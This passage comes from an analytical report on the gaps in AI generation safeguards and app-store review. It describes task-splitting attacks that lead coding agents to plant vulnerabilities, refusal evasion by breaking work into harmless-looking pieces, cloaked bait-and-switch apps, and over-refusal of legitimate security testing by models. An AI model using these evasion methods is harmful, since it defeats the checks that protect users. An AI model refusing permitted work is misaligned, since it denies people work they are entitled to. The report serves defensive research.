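The labels may again be unreliable. A language model judged the runs, and in 22% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs it awarded a point for a login page without "demo" labels, although it found no login page in any of them. Such errors could raise a run with a phishing email but no login page to the success threshold.

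Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *MOSAIC-Bench*, studied a different danger, in which someone with access to a company's task list uses its coding agent to plant a security hole in otherwise legitimate software. They wrote 199 series of three tasks that look routine separately but together create a hole. After an agent finished a series, the researchers ran an automated attack on the resulting program to check whether the hole was real.

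Depending on the agent, 53% to 86% of the series ended in exploitable code. The nine agents refused only two of roughly 5,400 tasks in total. When the researchers directly asked four of the agents for the same vulnerabilities, the agents produced vulnerable code 0% to 20.4% of the time. Claude models mostly refused, while OpenAI's Codex models mostly wrote a secure version instead.

One possible explanation is that the agents could not remember the earlier tasks, since each task began a new session. Steinberg and Gal tested this by keeping all three tasks in the same conversation. They estimate that this closed only about half of the gap. GPT 5.4's rate barely improved, falling from 61.8% to 59.8%. Even with the full history, the agents often failed to notice what they were building.

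These percentages measure how often a carefully prepared attack succeeds. The researchers kept only about half of their candidate series, choosing ones that looked like normal tasks. The percentages do not describe ordinary programming work or measure how often anyone attempts such an attack.

### Detecting the combined result

Steinberg and Gal also tested AI reviewers that saw the combined code changes, as a publication check might. On average, ten reviewer setups approved 24.8% of the confirmed holes. Access to the rest of the program reduced this to 16.4%. In five setups, the researchers told the reviewer to think like an attacker, and the share approved fell to between 3.0% and 17.6%.

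A small, inexpensive model could do the review. With the attacker-minded instructions, the open-weight model Gemma-4-E4B-it missed 11.6% of the holes. It falsely flagged 4.6% of 608 real code changes and cost about a tenth of a cent per review. This supports the argument that a check has an advantage when it sees the assembled program. But nobody had designed the attacks to fool a reviewer with these instructions, so a determined attacker might do better.

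An AI company trying to stop a phishing project has a harder job, because the attacker may assemble the parts somewhere else. Isak and Dressman's detector, also called Magnet, tries to reconstruct the project from the models' outputs. Experts first list the components that an attack needs. The detector then records which of them each conversation produced, combines each user's records, and flags the user if they include enough components of any one attack. Repeated components count only once, so an attacker can't easily hide the evidence by producing duplicates.

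In a test of 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each conversation separately missed 55.4% of attacks, while Magnet missed 25%. A simpler method, which picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, missed 28%, so most of Magnet's improvement came simply from looking across conversations.

Magnet's published scores imply that about 95% of the users it flagged were attackers. If half of the test scenarios were attacks, the false-alarm rate was about 3.6%. At that rate, on a service where only one user in 100 is an attacker, fewer than one in five flagged users would be attackers.

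The detector also can detect only the attacks that experts have listed. Isak and Dressman assumed that the attacker uses a single account, so their results don't apply to someone who spreads the work over several accounts.

### What refusals cost security testers

A few of the thirteen sets that Young and Moody reviewed include harmless requests, which are needed to measure over-refusal. JailbreakBench, for instance, pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one.

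The clearest recent figures on over-refusal come from *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which tested models on 39 practice hacking challenges, three times each, in July. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 106. The older GPT-5.5 refused in seven and solved 94.1% of the challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, never refused and solved 86.4%.

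The models rarely refused defensive work, in which they investigated records of past attacks. Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. So the models were refusing to carry out attacks, even on practice exercises built for that purpose, rather than refusing security work in general.

The way refusals were counted may have exaggerated some of their effect. Kassianik and colleagues looked for typical phrases of apology or refusal, and for blocks by the provider, and ended a run at the first one they detected. A model that would have continued after hesitating therefore could not.

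For *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents in September to find and exploit weaknesses in 13 Android apps. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%, although both used accounts that Anthropic had verified for security work. Of the 66 runs with a refusal, 11 still produced a successful attack, because the agent had saved the attack before refusing or carried on afterwards.

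Building and running the test uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, and the apps' maintainers had validated 12 of them. One allowed a malicious app to fake a phone's location, which could unlock the owner's front door.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of Kassianik and colleagues' 117 runs, but Zhang and colleagues found no refusals in the available transcripts from the same model. The teams used different tasks and agent software, and their accounts may have had different permissions. A single over-refusal rate for a model therefore means little, as does a single miss rate.

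Some of these refusals may have been correct, since a thief could send the same requests. Account verification is supposed to distinguish legitimate users from thieves, but verified accounts were often refused in this experiment. The experiment did not compare them with unverified accounts, so verification may still have reduced refusals.

Security testers are a small and unusual group of users, so the rate at which AI refuses their requests is a poor guide to ordinary app building. None of these experiments measured how often an AI app builder would refuse to build something like the freelancer's expense tracker. That rate is presumably much lower, but it affects far more people.

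### After a refusal

A refusal prevents harm only if the person gives up or ends up with something less effective. None of these experiments followed real people after a refusal. The testers continued or stopped as instructed.

The success rate for a single attempt understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. In PhishGen, about 27% of requests to GPT 5 led to a working page. If attempts were independent, someone who tried five times would have a 79% chance of getting at least one. Five attempts would take about eight minutes and cost about $3.55, based on the experiment's averages. Attempts are probably not fully independent, since a model that refuses to imitate one bank may keep refusing, but the chance of success would still be higher than for a single attempt.

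Guardio's script continued after ChatGPT and Claude refused, and both then supplied some of what the tester wanted. A real beginner might have stopped at the first refusal, tried another company's model, downloaded an open-weight one or found a phishing kit. Nobody knows how often beginners do each of these, so a refusal rate can't be converted into a number of attacks prevented.

A better study would follow users whose requests were refused and record whether they later obtained the same software. AI companies could do part of this with their own account records, by checking how many people reword a refused request and eventually succeed. They could not track anyone who switched to another company's model.

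## Software that passes review and then misbehaves

Researchers can test a publication check much as they test a model's refusals, by submitting something they know is bad and seeing whether it gets through. But stores are open to the public, so a test app that gets through could hurt someone. Researchers can avoid this by submitting harmless apps that contain a planted mistake or false details about the developer instead of an attack.

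### Test apps in real stores

In *Security Vetting Process of Smart-home Assistant Applications*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the voice-app stores of two smart-speaker systems, Amazon Alexa and Google Home. People use voice apps to manage bank accounts or control devices at home. Such an app often runs on its developer's own server, which should check that each request comes from Amazon or Google and is meant for that app. If it doesn't, an outsider may be able to send it commands.

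In September 2019, the team put an app through Amazon's automated tests in 18 set-ups, 16 of them faulty. The tests rejected 12 of the faulty ones, including every one with an invalid security certificate and those that accepted every request. In the four faulty set-ups that passed, the server confirmed that requests came from Amazon but skipped a later part of the verification. The researchers chose the mix of faults, so 4 out of 16 isn't a miss rate for real apps. Lovable's quick scan similarly finds a missing database rule but not a logic flaw.

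The researchers then submitted a vulnerable app to each store for human review before publication. Amazon and Google both approved it within one to two weeks, and neither flagged a security problem. Google's reviewers had no rule requiring the verification that the app lacked.

One app per store is a small sample, since even a review that caught 19 out of 20 such faults would approve a single test app one time in 20. But Hu and colleagues also searched the internet and found 219 servers for real Alexa apps with the same fault, so Amazon's approval of the test app was probably not a fluke. Some of these servers were connected with electric cars, smart locks and security cameras.

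The test app could have been the target of an attack but not the source of one. The researchers watched its server throughout, saw no requests except their own, and removed the app as soon as they had confirmed that it was available. They told both companies what they had found. Because they removed the app so quickly, neither company had a chance to notice it after publication, so the experiment measured whether the app would be approved but not how long it would stay in the store.

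The test therefore covers flawed software, which is closer to the freelancer's expense tracker than to the fake bank page. Hu and colleagues argue that the store should catch such flaws because many app developers have little security experience.

Stores also have to judge whether developers are who they claim to be. In *Mixed Signals*, Hageman, Feal and colleagues (2022) studied how well anyone can identify the company behind an Android app. Their case study of Google Play found that the store's vetting did not detect forged developer details at publication, although Google's policies prohibit impersonation. The forgery itself harmed nobody, but a thief could use the same weakness to publish under a reputable developer's name.

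Researchers can also skip the submission and test apps already in the stores. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, a team from Cornell and Georgetown tried 155 apps that put one person's face on another's picture. They found that 109 (70%) could make nude deepfakes (realistic fake images) of people who had not consented. Another 16 refused only some of the attempts.

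That 70% is the share of published apps that were harmful, which is different from the miss rate. The miss rate would be about 11% if developers had submitted 1,000 harmful face-swapping apps and the stores had let through these 109, but 100% if developers had submitted only these 109. The test also doesn't show whether an app had this ability during review or gained it later.

### A quotes tool that turned into Ads Manager

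Investigated cases are better evidence of what happens after approval. They matter for AI-built software because a reviewer has the same problem whether a person or a model wrote the code. AI may also make the problem more common, since a criminal can use it to produce and submit many working, innocent-looking apps with little effort.

*Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads* (Saleh, 2026) describes 19 iPhone apps, all released within 12 days, that posed as Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to run ads on Facebook and Instagram. Apple had approved them as harmless tools, such as a collection of quotes, a shop ledger and an audience map. After approval, a switch controlled by the developer turned each app into "Meta Ads Manager". The app then opened Facebook's real login page within itself and captured the session of anyone who signed in. The change didn't require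 an update, so Apple had nothing new to review.

On 30 November 2026, Saleh searched the App Store for "ads manager". The first result was a paid advertisement for one of the fakes, placed above Meta's own app. The next day, a different fake had the same position. Apple had a second chance to check the app when it sold the advertisement. Even without finding the hidden part, it could have noticed that the app was two weeks old, had no ratings, and had an icon resembling Meta's but a developer account in an individual's name.

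Saleh had reported the same scheme to Apple in July 2025, with samples as evidence. Apple took down the apps individually but closed the report as out of scope. Companies often limit their security reporting programmes to flaws in their own products, which may explain the decision. But removing individual apps did not fix the weakness, and the scheme worked again 16 months later, either for the same people or for others who had copied it.

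Hale (2026) reported in *Apple Pulls 19 Fake Meta Ads Manager Apps* on 3 December that Apple had removed the new apps too. If the app that Saleh saw advertised on 30 November stayed up until then, it was in the store for about 17 days. That is short compared with the 16 months between the report and the new apps, but long enough to buy the top place in search results.

### Photo apps that look different to different people

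A month earlier, Apple had removed 19 other apps, which hid sexual deepfake tools behind ordinary features, as AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reported on 2 November. The story drew on research in *Advertised by Design*, a report by the nonprofit AI Forensics. Lin (林, 2026) summarizes the investigation in a Taiwanese news article, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*.

The AI Forensics researchers began with the code of one Google Play app that offered new hairstyles and outfits. When they installed it from its ordinary store page, it worked as described. People who came through certain ads on Meta's platforms could see a different interface, loaded from the web, for making sexual images. WIRED described another app, which offered pet portraits, that also changed its interface under certain conditions.

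The researchers then used the settings of related websites to trace 444 app records. They did not mean that all 444 had been in the stores at once. On 11 September, 27 were available on Google Play and 21 on the App Store. The researchers also found more than 84,000 advertisements since January that fitted the network's pattern. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that they traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. ("Nudify" apps make fake nude images from photographs of real people.)

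Apple told WIRED that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later replaced the web content the apps loaded. It removed the 19 apps after the magazine gave it the web addresses involved. Google did not comment, but according to Lin it had removed most of the apps involved from its store before WIRED contacted it. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets linked to the addresses, and had blocked 209 apps from advertising.

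### One inspection and continuing control

In both cases the store inspected an app once, while the developer kept control of what it would do afterwards. Apple gave this explanation for the deepfake apps, but it covers only part of what AI Forensics found. If a developer replaces an app's content after approval, a reviewer who returns a month later will see the replacement. But AI Forensics found an app that showed people different things depending on how they had reached it. The harmful interface may therefore have existed during review, and a reviewer who installed the app in the ordinary way would not have seen it, however often they checked. Showing inspectors something different from what other people see is usually called cloaking, and a developer can combine it with changes after approval.

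Stores can't simply ban remote control, because honest developers use it too. A remote switch, or feature flag, lets a developer turn off a broken feature at once instead of waiting days for a new review. In *Section 2.3.1 of the App Store Review Guidelines and Feature Flags*, an undated discussion on Apple's developer forum, one participant suggests updating the app's description when a major feature goes live, or releasing the feature in an ordinary update. Another gives an anecdote about a developer who hid features that would have required an age rating of 17+ and switched them on after each review. The switch would look the same to a reviewer whether the developer planned to use it honestly or to evade review.

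Checks at generation would probably not have caught the fake Ads Manager apps either. A quotes tool, a remote switch and a window that opens Facebook's login page are all ordinary requests to make of a model, and the developer could have made them separately. A request to copy the look of Ads Manager would be more revealing.

### Apple's rule against bait and switch

Apple changed its guidelines on 16 October 2026, before either case became public and several weeks before the fake Ads Manager apps appeared. It had been under pressure for most of the year. Mendes (2026), in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*, writes that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of nudify apps in the App Store in January. In April, the group reported that Apple's search suggestions and advertisements had led people to such apps.

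The new rule, 2.5.19, forbids developers from hiding what an app does during review and then adding harmful features after approval. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026) that Apple may remove the app and expel the developer from its developer programme. The problem went beyond deepfakes. The Japanese site すまほん!! reports in *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026) that other approved apps had turned into gambling sites.

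The rule clarifies Apple's position but adds little, since the guidelines already banned hidden and dormant features. In *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets*, Rijo (2026) treats this rule as a restatement of existing policy and notes that neither of Apple's two announcements gave an effective date for the changes.

A rule also doesn't help a reviewer see a hidden feature. It can only work by deterring developers, and that depends on what they stand to lose. IT之家 recounts that earlier in 2026, Apple warned Elon Musk's AI company xAI that it might remove the chatbot Grok over sexualized deepfakes. xAI added safeguards, and Apple approved the updated version. xAI has a well-known product and needs to stay in the store, but someone who publishes a fake Ads Manager from a new account has much less to lose and can open another account.

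All 19 fake Ads Manager apps came out after Apple published the rule, so the rule did not deter everyone. It may have deterred others, but a single case is not enough to tell.

### Reviewing apps again

The most obvious remedy is to repeat the review. How much it helps depends on how often the store looks and on the chance that it sees the harmful behaviour each time. Suppose a store rechecks every app once every 30 days and has a 20% chance of seeing the behaviour on each occasion. If an app turns harmful at a random point between checks, the next check is on average 15 days away. With a 20% chance each time, the store needs five checks on average, so the expected time to detection is

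15 + (4 × 30) = 135 days.

The same calculation gives these results for other assumptions:

| Time between checks | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20% | 135 days |
| 7 days | 20% | 32 days |
| 30 days | 80% | 23 days |
| 7 days | 80% | 5 days |

In this example, a store gains slightly more by making each check four times as likely to see the behaviour than by checking about four times as often. It could improve each check by using ordinary phones and home internet connections, and by following an app's advertisements as a customer would. The calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of success. If an app recognizes the reviewers every time, that chance is zero, and even daily checks will find nothing.

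People could not do all this checking by hand. Hageman and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.65 million apps on Google Play at the time of their study. Checking each app once for ten minutes would take about 440,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 245 people. Checking them every month would take almost 3,000 people.

A store would therefore have to automate most of the checks and choose carefully what human reviewers examine. The fake Ads Manager apps suggest an inexpensive rule of reviewing an app again whenever its developer is new and buys an advertisement on the name of another company's product. Some honest competitors also buy these advertisements, so the store should treat the purchase as a reason to investigate, not as proof of fraud.

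### Restricting what an app can load

Stores can also forbid apps from downloading new code after approval, and Apple restricts downloaded code that changes what an app does. This blocks the most direct way to change an app after approval, because developers then have to put new code in an update, which the store can review.

It would not have stopped either of the schemes described here. The hidden part of the fake Ads Manager apps was already in the package that Apple approved, and the developer only had to switch it on. The deepfake apps loaded web content, as ordinary news and shopping apps do.

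A less drastic restriction would require developers to list the web addresses their apps can load, and would block all others. The owner of a listed address could still change what it displays, but the store would know which addresses to recheck and could find every app that used a bad one. Apple removed 19 apps once it knew the addresses behind the deepfake network, so this information can evidently be enough to act on. Apps that have to open arbitrary pages, such as browsers and email programs, would need an exemption, which criminals might then try to claim.

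### Watching the app on the phone

An app can behave differently for a reviewer than for a victim. A scanner on the victim's phone has an advantage over any reviewer, because to harm the owner the app has to misbehave on that phone, where the scanner can observe it. Google's Play Protect already checks Android apps after installation.

The scanner still has to recognize the behaviour as harmful. The fake Ads Manager apps opened Facebook's real login page, so a tool that looked for imitation login pages would have found nothing wrong. The problem was that an unrelated app had opened the page and could take over the session. In the deepfake apps, editing a holiday photograph differs from making an abusive image mainly in the picture itself. To tell the two apart, a scanner would have to examine people's private photographs, which many would reasonably refuse to allow.

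Control over the phone also affects what a takedown achieves. In October 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* described a test in which accounts set up for a 13-year-old boy could access 135 nudify apps. When Apple and Google removed some of the apps from their stores, the copies on the test phones kept working. By comparison, when Google identifies a Chrome extension as malware, Chrome disables it on every device.

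Apple and Google might hesitate to disable apps that people also use for harmless purposes. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, so they presumably include popular photo editors. If the harmful part of an app comes from a server, taking down the server would disable that part in every installed copy and leave the rest of the app working. That requires the web host's cooperation, and the developer may move to another host.

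### Linking related accounts

When someone releases 19 versions of the same fraud in 12 days, a store that catches one may be able to find the rest. AI Forensics connected hundreds of app records without access to Apple's or Google's account data. The companies could presumably do better, because they can also see payment details and sign-in records.

Operators do not always act on such links. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found in September that many of the ads came from easily identifiable repeat offenders. The count of at least 11,000 is far below AI Forensics' 84,000, probably in part because their methods differed. AI Forensics counted ads that matched one network's pattern, so its total depends heavily on how reliable that pattern is.

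*Mixed Signals* found that even several clues together were not enough to link apps reliably to their developers. Hageman and colleagues analysed about 2.5 million listings from five Android stores, collected between December 2019 and October 2021. The names, email addresses and websites that developers supplied were often missing and changed over time. Many researchers had relied instead on signing certificates, which show whether an update comes from the same source as the original app. But unrelated developers can share a certificate if they use the same app-building tool. One radio app had a certificate from such a tool, a developer name from a different company, and a privacy policy at a broken address that belonged to neither.

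AI app builders could make this harder, because thousands of honest customers and a few criminals may use the same templates and hosting service, and similar code. If a builder had 5,000 customers and ten were criminals, a store that banned every app sharing the builder's certificate with a known fraud would ban 4,990 honest people to stop those ten. An obscure web address that appears in 20 supposedly independent apps is much stronger evidence of a connection than a common template.

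Linking accounts can also help reviewers spot suspicious software that a single review would miss, even if they never see the hidden behaviour. Each decoy in the fake Ads Manager scheme looked harmless alone, but a reviewer who knew that the same person had submitted a quotes tool, a shop ledger and an audience map from different accounts would have had a reason to examine all of them more closely.

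### Failures that nobody notices

The investigated cases were discovered partly because the people behind them advertised. Saleh found a fake at the top of a search page, and AI Forensics could search a public library of Meta's advertisements. Someone who used a disguised app against a few chosen victims, without advertising it, might go unnoticed for much longer. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how long a typical disguised app lasts.

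They also leave out the disguised apps that reviewers catch, which makes review look worse than it is. Disguised apps that passed review and haven't been discovered have the opposite effect, and nobody outside the stores can tell which effect is larger. Apple's yearly count of apps it removes for bait and switch doesn't settle this, because it covers only the ones Apple caught.

The deepfake network comes closest to providing a total against which removals can be measured. On 11 September, 48 of its 444 app records were still available. The stores may not have taken down all of the other 89%, because some of those apps may never have been published and developers often withdraw their own apps when they move on to new ones. The total also includes only the apps that AI Forensics's method connected to the network.

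A store's security staff could measure its miss rate by submitting, say, 200 harmless apps without warning the reviewers. After approval, each app would change to show a hidden, inoffensive page. The staff could count how many apps passed and how long each one lasted before someone noticed. If they kept the apps out of public search results and limited downloads to their own phones, no customer would come across them.

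## What AI companies and app stores report about their own checks

In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed after approval to defraud people, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). All of them had passed review, so review failed at least that many times. Operators seldom publish figures this close to a count of what their checks missed, but this one still doesn't give the rate at which review misses such apps.

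### What Apple rejects and removes

Apple publishes a press release on fraud every year. Since 2023 it has also published a transparency report, which it agreed to do when it settled a lawsuit with developers (MacRumors, *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data*, 2025). The 2025 figures below come from the press release and Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The 2024 figures come from Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025), MacRumors and AppleInsider.

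| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 7.7 million | 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected | 1.93 million | 2.09 million |
| Rejected for privacy violations | 400,000 | 443,000 |
| Rejected for spam, copying or misleading users | 320,000 | 371,000 |
| Rejected for hidden features | 43,000 | 22,000 |
| Apps removed, all reasons | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Apps removed for bait and switch | 17,000 | 59,000 |
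| Developer accounts terminated | 146,747 | 193,035 |

Apple rejected 23% of submissions in 2025, including more than 1.2 million submissions of new apps and nearly 800,000 updates to existing ones. Developers can submit an app several times before Apple approves it, and each attempt counts, so 23% is not the share of apps that were harmful. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them.

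The transparency report groups rejections by section of Apple's guidelines and has no category for malware. Apple cited the "performance" section in almost two thirds of the rejections (1.35 million) and the "safety" section in only 151,159. A submission can break several rules, so these counts overlap. The performance section covers apps that crash or contain placeholder text, but also hidden features and bait and switch. If a reviewer had caught one of the fake Ads Manager apps, Apple might have counted it under the same heading as an app that crashes.

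Apple's removals also mix different kinds of cases, with 90,608 apps removed for fraud and 72,271 in a cleanup of outdated apps. The third most common reason accounts for only 1,177 removals, so the 59,000 bait-and-switch apps are almost certainly counted as fraud and would make up about two thirds of those cases.

### Trying to calculate a miss rate

Calculating a miss rate for bait and switch requires knowing how many such apps reviewers stopped. The closest figure is the 22,000 submissions that Apple rejected for hidden features. If all of those were bait-and-switch attempts, reviewers missed 59,000 out of 81,000, or 73%. If the 371,000 submissions rejected for spam, copying and misleading users were also bait-and-switch attempts, the miss rate falls to 13%.

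Neither percentage is a usable estimate, because some hidden features are harmless, one app can account for several rejections, and both calculations leave out the changed apps that Apple never found. The result is either 13% or 73% depending on which rejections count as the same kind of fraud, which can't be determined from Apple's figures.

The change since 2024 is also hard to interpret. Rejections for hidden features fell by almost half, while removals for bait and switch more than tripled. Apple may have become better at finding apps that change after approval, or developers may have become better at hiding features from reviewers. The 2025 release ties bait and switch to financial fraud, while the 2024 release describes it more loosely, so Apple may also have sorted its cases differently.

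In 2025, Apple blocked more than 2.5 million submissions to TestFlight, its service for testing unreleased apps, for fraud or security reasons. That is more than it rejected from the App Store for all reasons combined. Apple doesn't give the total number of TestFlight submissions. It also doesn't separate fraud from security, so outsiders can't tell how many of the blocked submissions were malware.

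MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports that fraudulent apps still get past review "from time to time". Apple's figures are not enough to calculate how often this happens.

### Google Play's falling totals

Google publishes fewer figures about its store, but they have changed more. The first two rows come from its annual reports for those years.

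| Year | Rule-breaking apps blocked | Developer accounts banned | Blocked apps per banned account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 | 7 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 | 15 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 | 22 |

Google presents the 2025 figures as evidence that developer verification, mandatory pre-review checks and testing requirements discourage criminals from submitting malicious apps. This is plausible, because criminals can't replace accounts as easily when they have to prove an identity for each one.

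However, deterrence doesn't fit the change from 2023 to 2024 very well, because bans fell by more than half while blocked apps rose slightly. If criminals had been giving up, both should have fallen. The remaining criminals could have submitted more apps each, but that can't be confirmed from the last column, which includes apps from honest developers whom Google never banned.

Those honest developers may explain much of the fall in blocked apps in 2025. Google expanded the automatic checks that developers can run before submitting an app, which catch problems such as broken links to privacy policies. A developer who fixes the link before submitting no longer adds to the number of blocked apps, so that number can fall even if criminals behave as they did before.

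Google might also have caught a smaller share of the rule-breaking apps. If developers submitted 2.5 million of them in both 2024 and 2025, Google's totals imply that the number it missed rose from 140,000 to 750,000. If Google instead caught 95% in both years, the number it missed fell from about 124,000 to 92,000. The first case is less likely, since Google added its latest AI models to the review process in 2025, but the published totals are consistent with both.

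Some attackers may have moved outside Google Play, where Google's phone scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps in 2025. Google may also have changed how it counts blocked apps. It doesn't explain whether three rejected versions of an app count as one blocked app or three.

Apple's rejections rose by 8% in 2025, but submissions rose by 18%, so the share it rejected fell from 25% to 23%. Google's share can't be calculated because it doesn't publish the number of submissions, which is the most useful missing figure. Both companies present their counts as evidence that their checks work, although Apple's count of rejections rose and Google's count of blocked apps fell.

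### Bans at AI companies

AI companies mostly report the accounts they ban, not the requests they refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). It doesn't break these totals down by reason. They can include people who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, as well as people who built malware.

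Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. The company included only accounts for which it had enough detail, so 832 is not the total number of people who misused Claude this way.

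Successful appeals are a poor measure of how many bans and app removals were mistaken, because each company judged its own decisions and many people with a good case may never have appealed. Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025 after 52,000 appeals (about 3%). It received about one appeal for every 28 bans. Apple restored 423 apps in 2025 after 26,305 appeals (1.6%).

### Malicious software that the companies found

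Case studies show more clearly how generation checks fail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It presents them as the most notable cases, not typical ones.

A studio based in China used Claude to build a network of more than 20 dating apps and to write messages in them. About three quarters of the profiles were AI characters that the apps presented as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers for money.

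The studio also designed its apps to get past the stores' checks. The apps could show reviewers a different interface, and the studio varied the code from app to app so that similarity checks, such as the AI-based ones Apple says it uses, would not link them. Anthropic could see the scheme in the developers' documentation, which a store reviewer would not normally receive, and passed the details to Apple and Google.

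In another case, Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian surveillance units. One unit built and released a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of people on social networks. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. If the extension ran in ordinary versions of Firefox, it also passed Mozilla's automated validation.

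In a third case, Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware and fake login pages. Refusal figures from outside experiments are rare. If Anthropic means exactly ten requests, the true miss rate for such requests could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller, harmless-looking tasks. The same was broadly true in Isak and Dressman's experiment.

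OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Several were developing malware. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes Russian-speaking users who worked on Windows malware linked to a booby-trapped video game tool. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers users who tried to develop programs to steal passwords and control other people's computers.

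OpenAI's 2026 reports focus on misuse other than malware. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains seven case studies on scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so these reports don't show whether fewer people were using ChatGPT to write malware.

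Google can look for AI-built malware in more places. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity in Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security business. A break-in can reveal malware written by any company's model. The November 2025 edition reported that attackers had begun to use malware that relies on AI to change its behaviour while it runs. This is another way for a program to change after it has been checked for publication.

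Along with the May edition, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit.

### How the companies found out, and how late

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* reports that the company finds misuse through its own detection tools and enforcement staff, tips from partners, and public information. Outsiders sometimes see part of an operation first. For example, OpenAI found that a group of Korean-language accounts working on malware overlapped with activity that the security company Trellix had described in connection with attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea.

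The companies rarely report how long they take to ban a user after the first harmful request, but in some cases it has taken weeks. A political hacker ran a campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and another group used one stolen key for about three weeks. Stolen keys make account review less useful because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer.

An AI company can also ban a user after the user's software no longer depends on its service. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which disrupted further development, but the intelligence service runs the system on its own computers with a local model. An app store that discovers a harmful app can at least stop new downloads, but an AI company has no equivalent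 power over a program that has left its service.

Unlike app stores, Anthropic can watch a project develop, and it sometimes catches people before they finish. But its reports cover only the projects it noticed. Like Apple's 59,000 removals, they give a minimum number of failures but don't show how many others there were.

### A weaker model instead of a refusal

A generation check can send a request to a different model instead of allowing or refusing it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request for signs of misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. If they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user receives a notice about the switch.

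Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that requests to Fable 5 and its successors for malware, exploits and attack tools now go to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The classifiers check the files and web pages the model reads as well as what the user types. Anthropic also reroutes riskier cybersecurity requests from Opus 5 and 5.5.

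Rerouting reduces harm only if the weaker model is worse at the harmful task. Rerouting therefore makes sense for requests to find unknown vulnerabilities, where Fable's skill is exceptional. It helps much less with fake bank pages, which much older models could build in Ji and colleagues' experiment. Protection against those pages comes from Opus 4.8 refusing to build them. The model rarely produced a login page in Isak and Dressman's phishing runs.

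Honest users are usually better off with an answer from a weaker model than with none, so a company that sends flagged requests to a weaker model can flag more of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some of the requests that triggered it were harmless, but it didn't say how many. If 4% of sessions were switched and one session in 1,000 was malicious, 97.5% of the switched sessions would be harmless even if the classifiers caught every malicious one.

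Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that new classifiers reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, while still generally catching harmful and dual-use research. So most of the earlier switches were probably for questions that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer. The 85% figure may not apply to requests for software, because the original biology classifiers were unusually broad.

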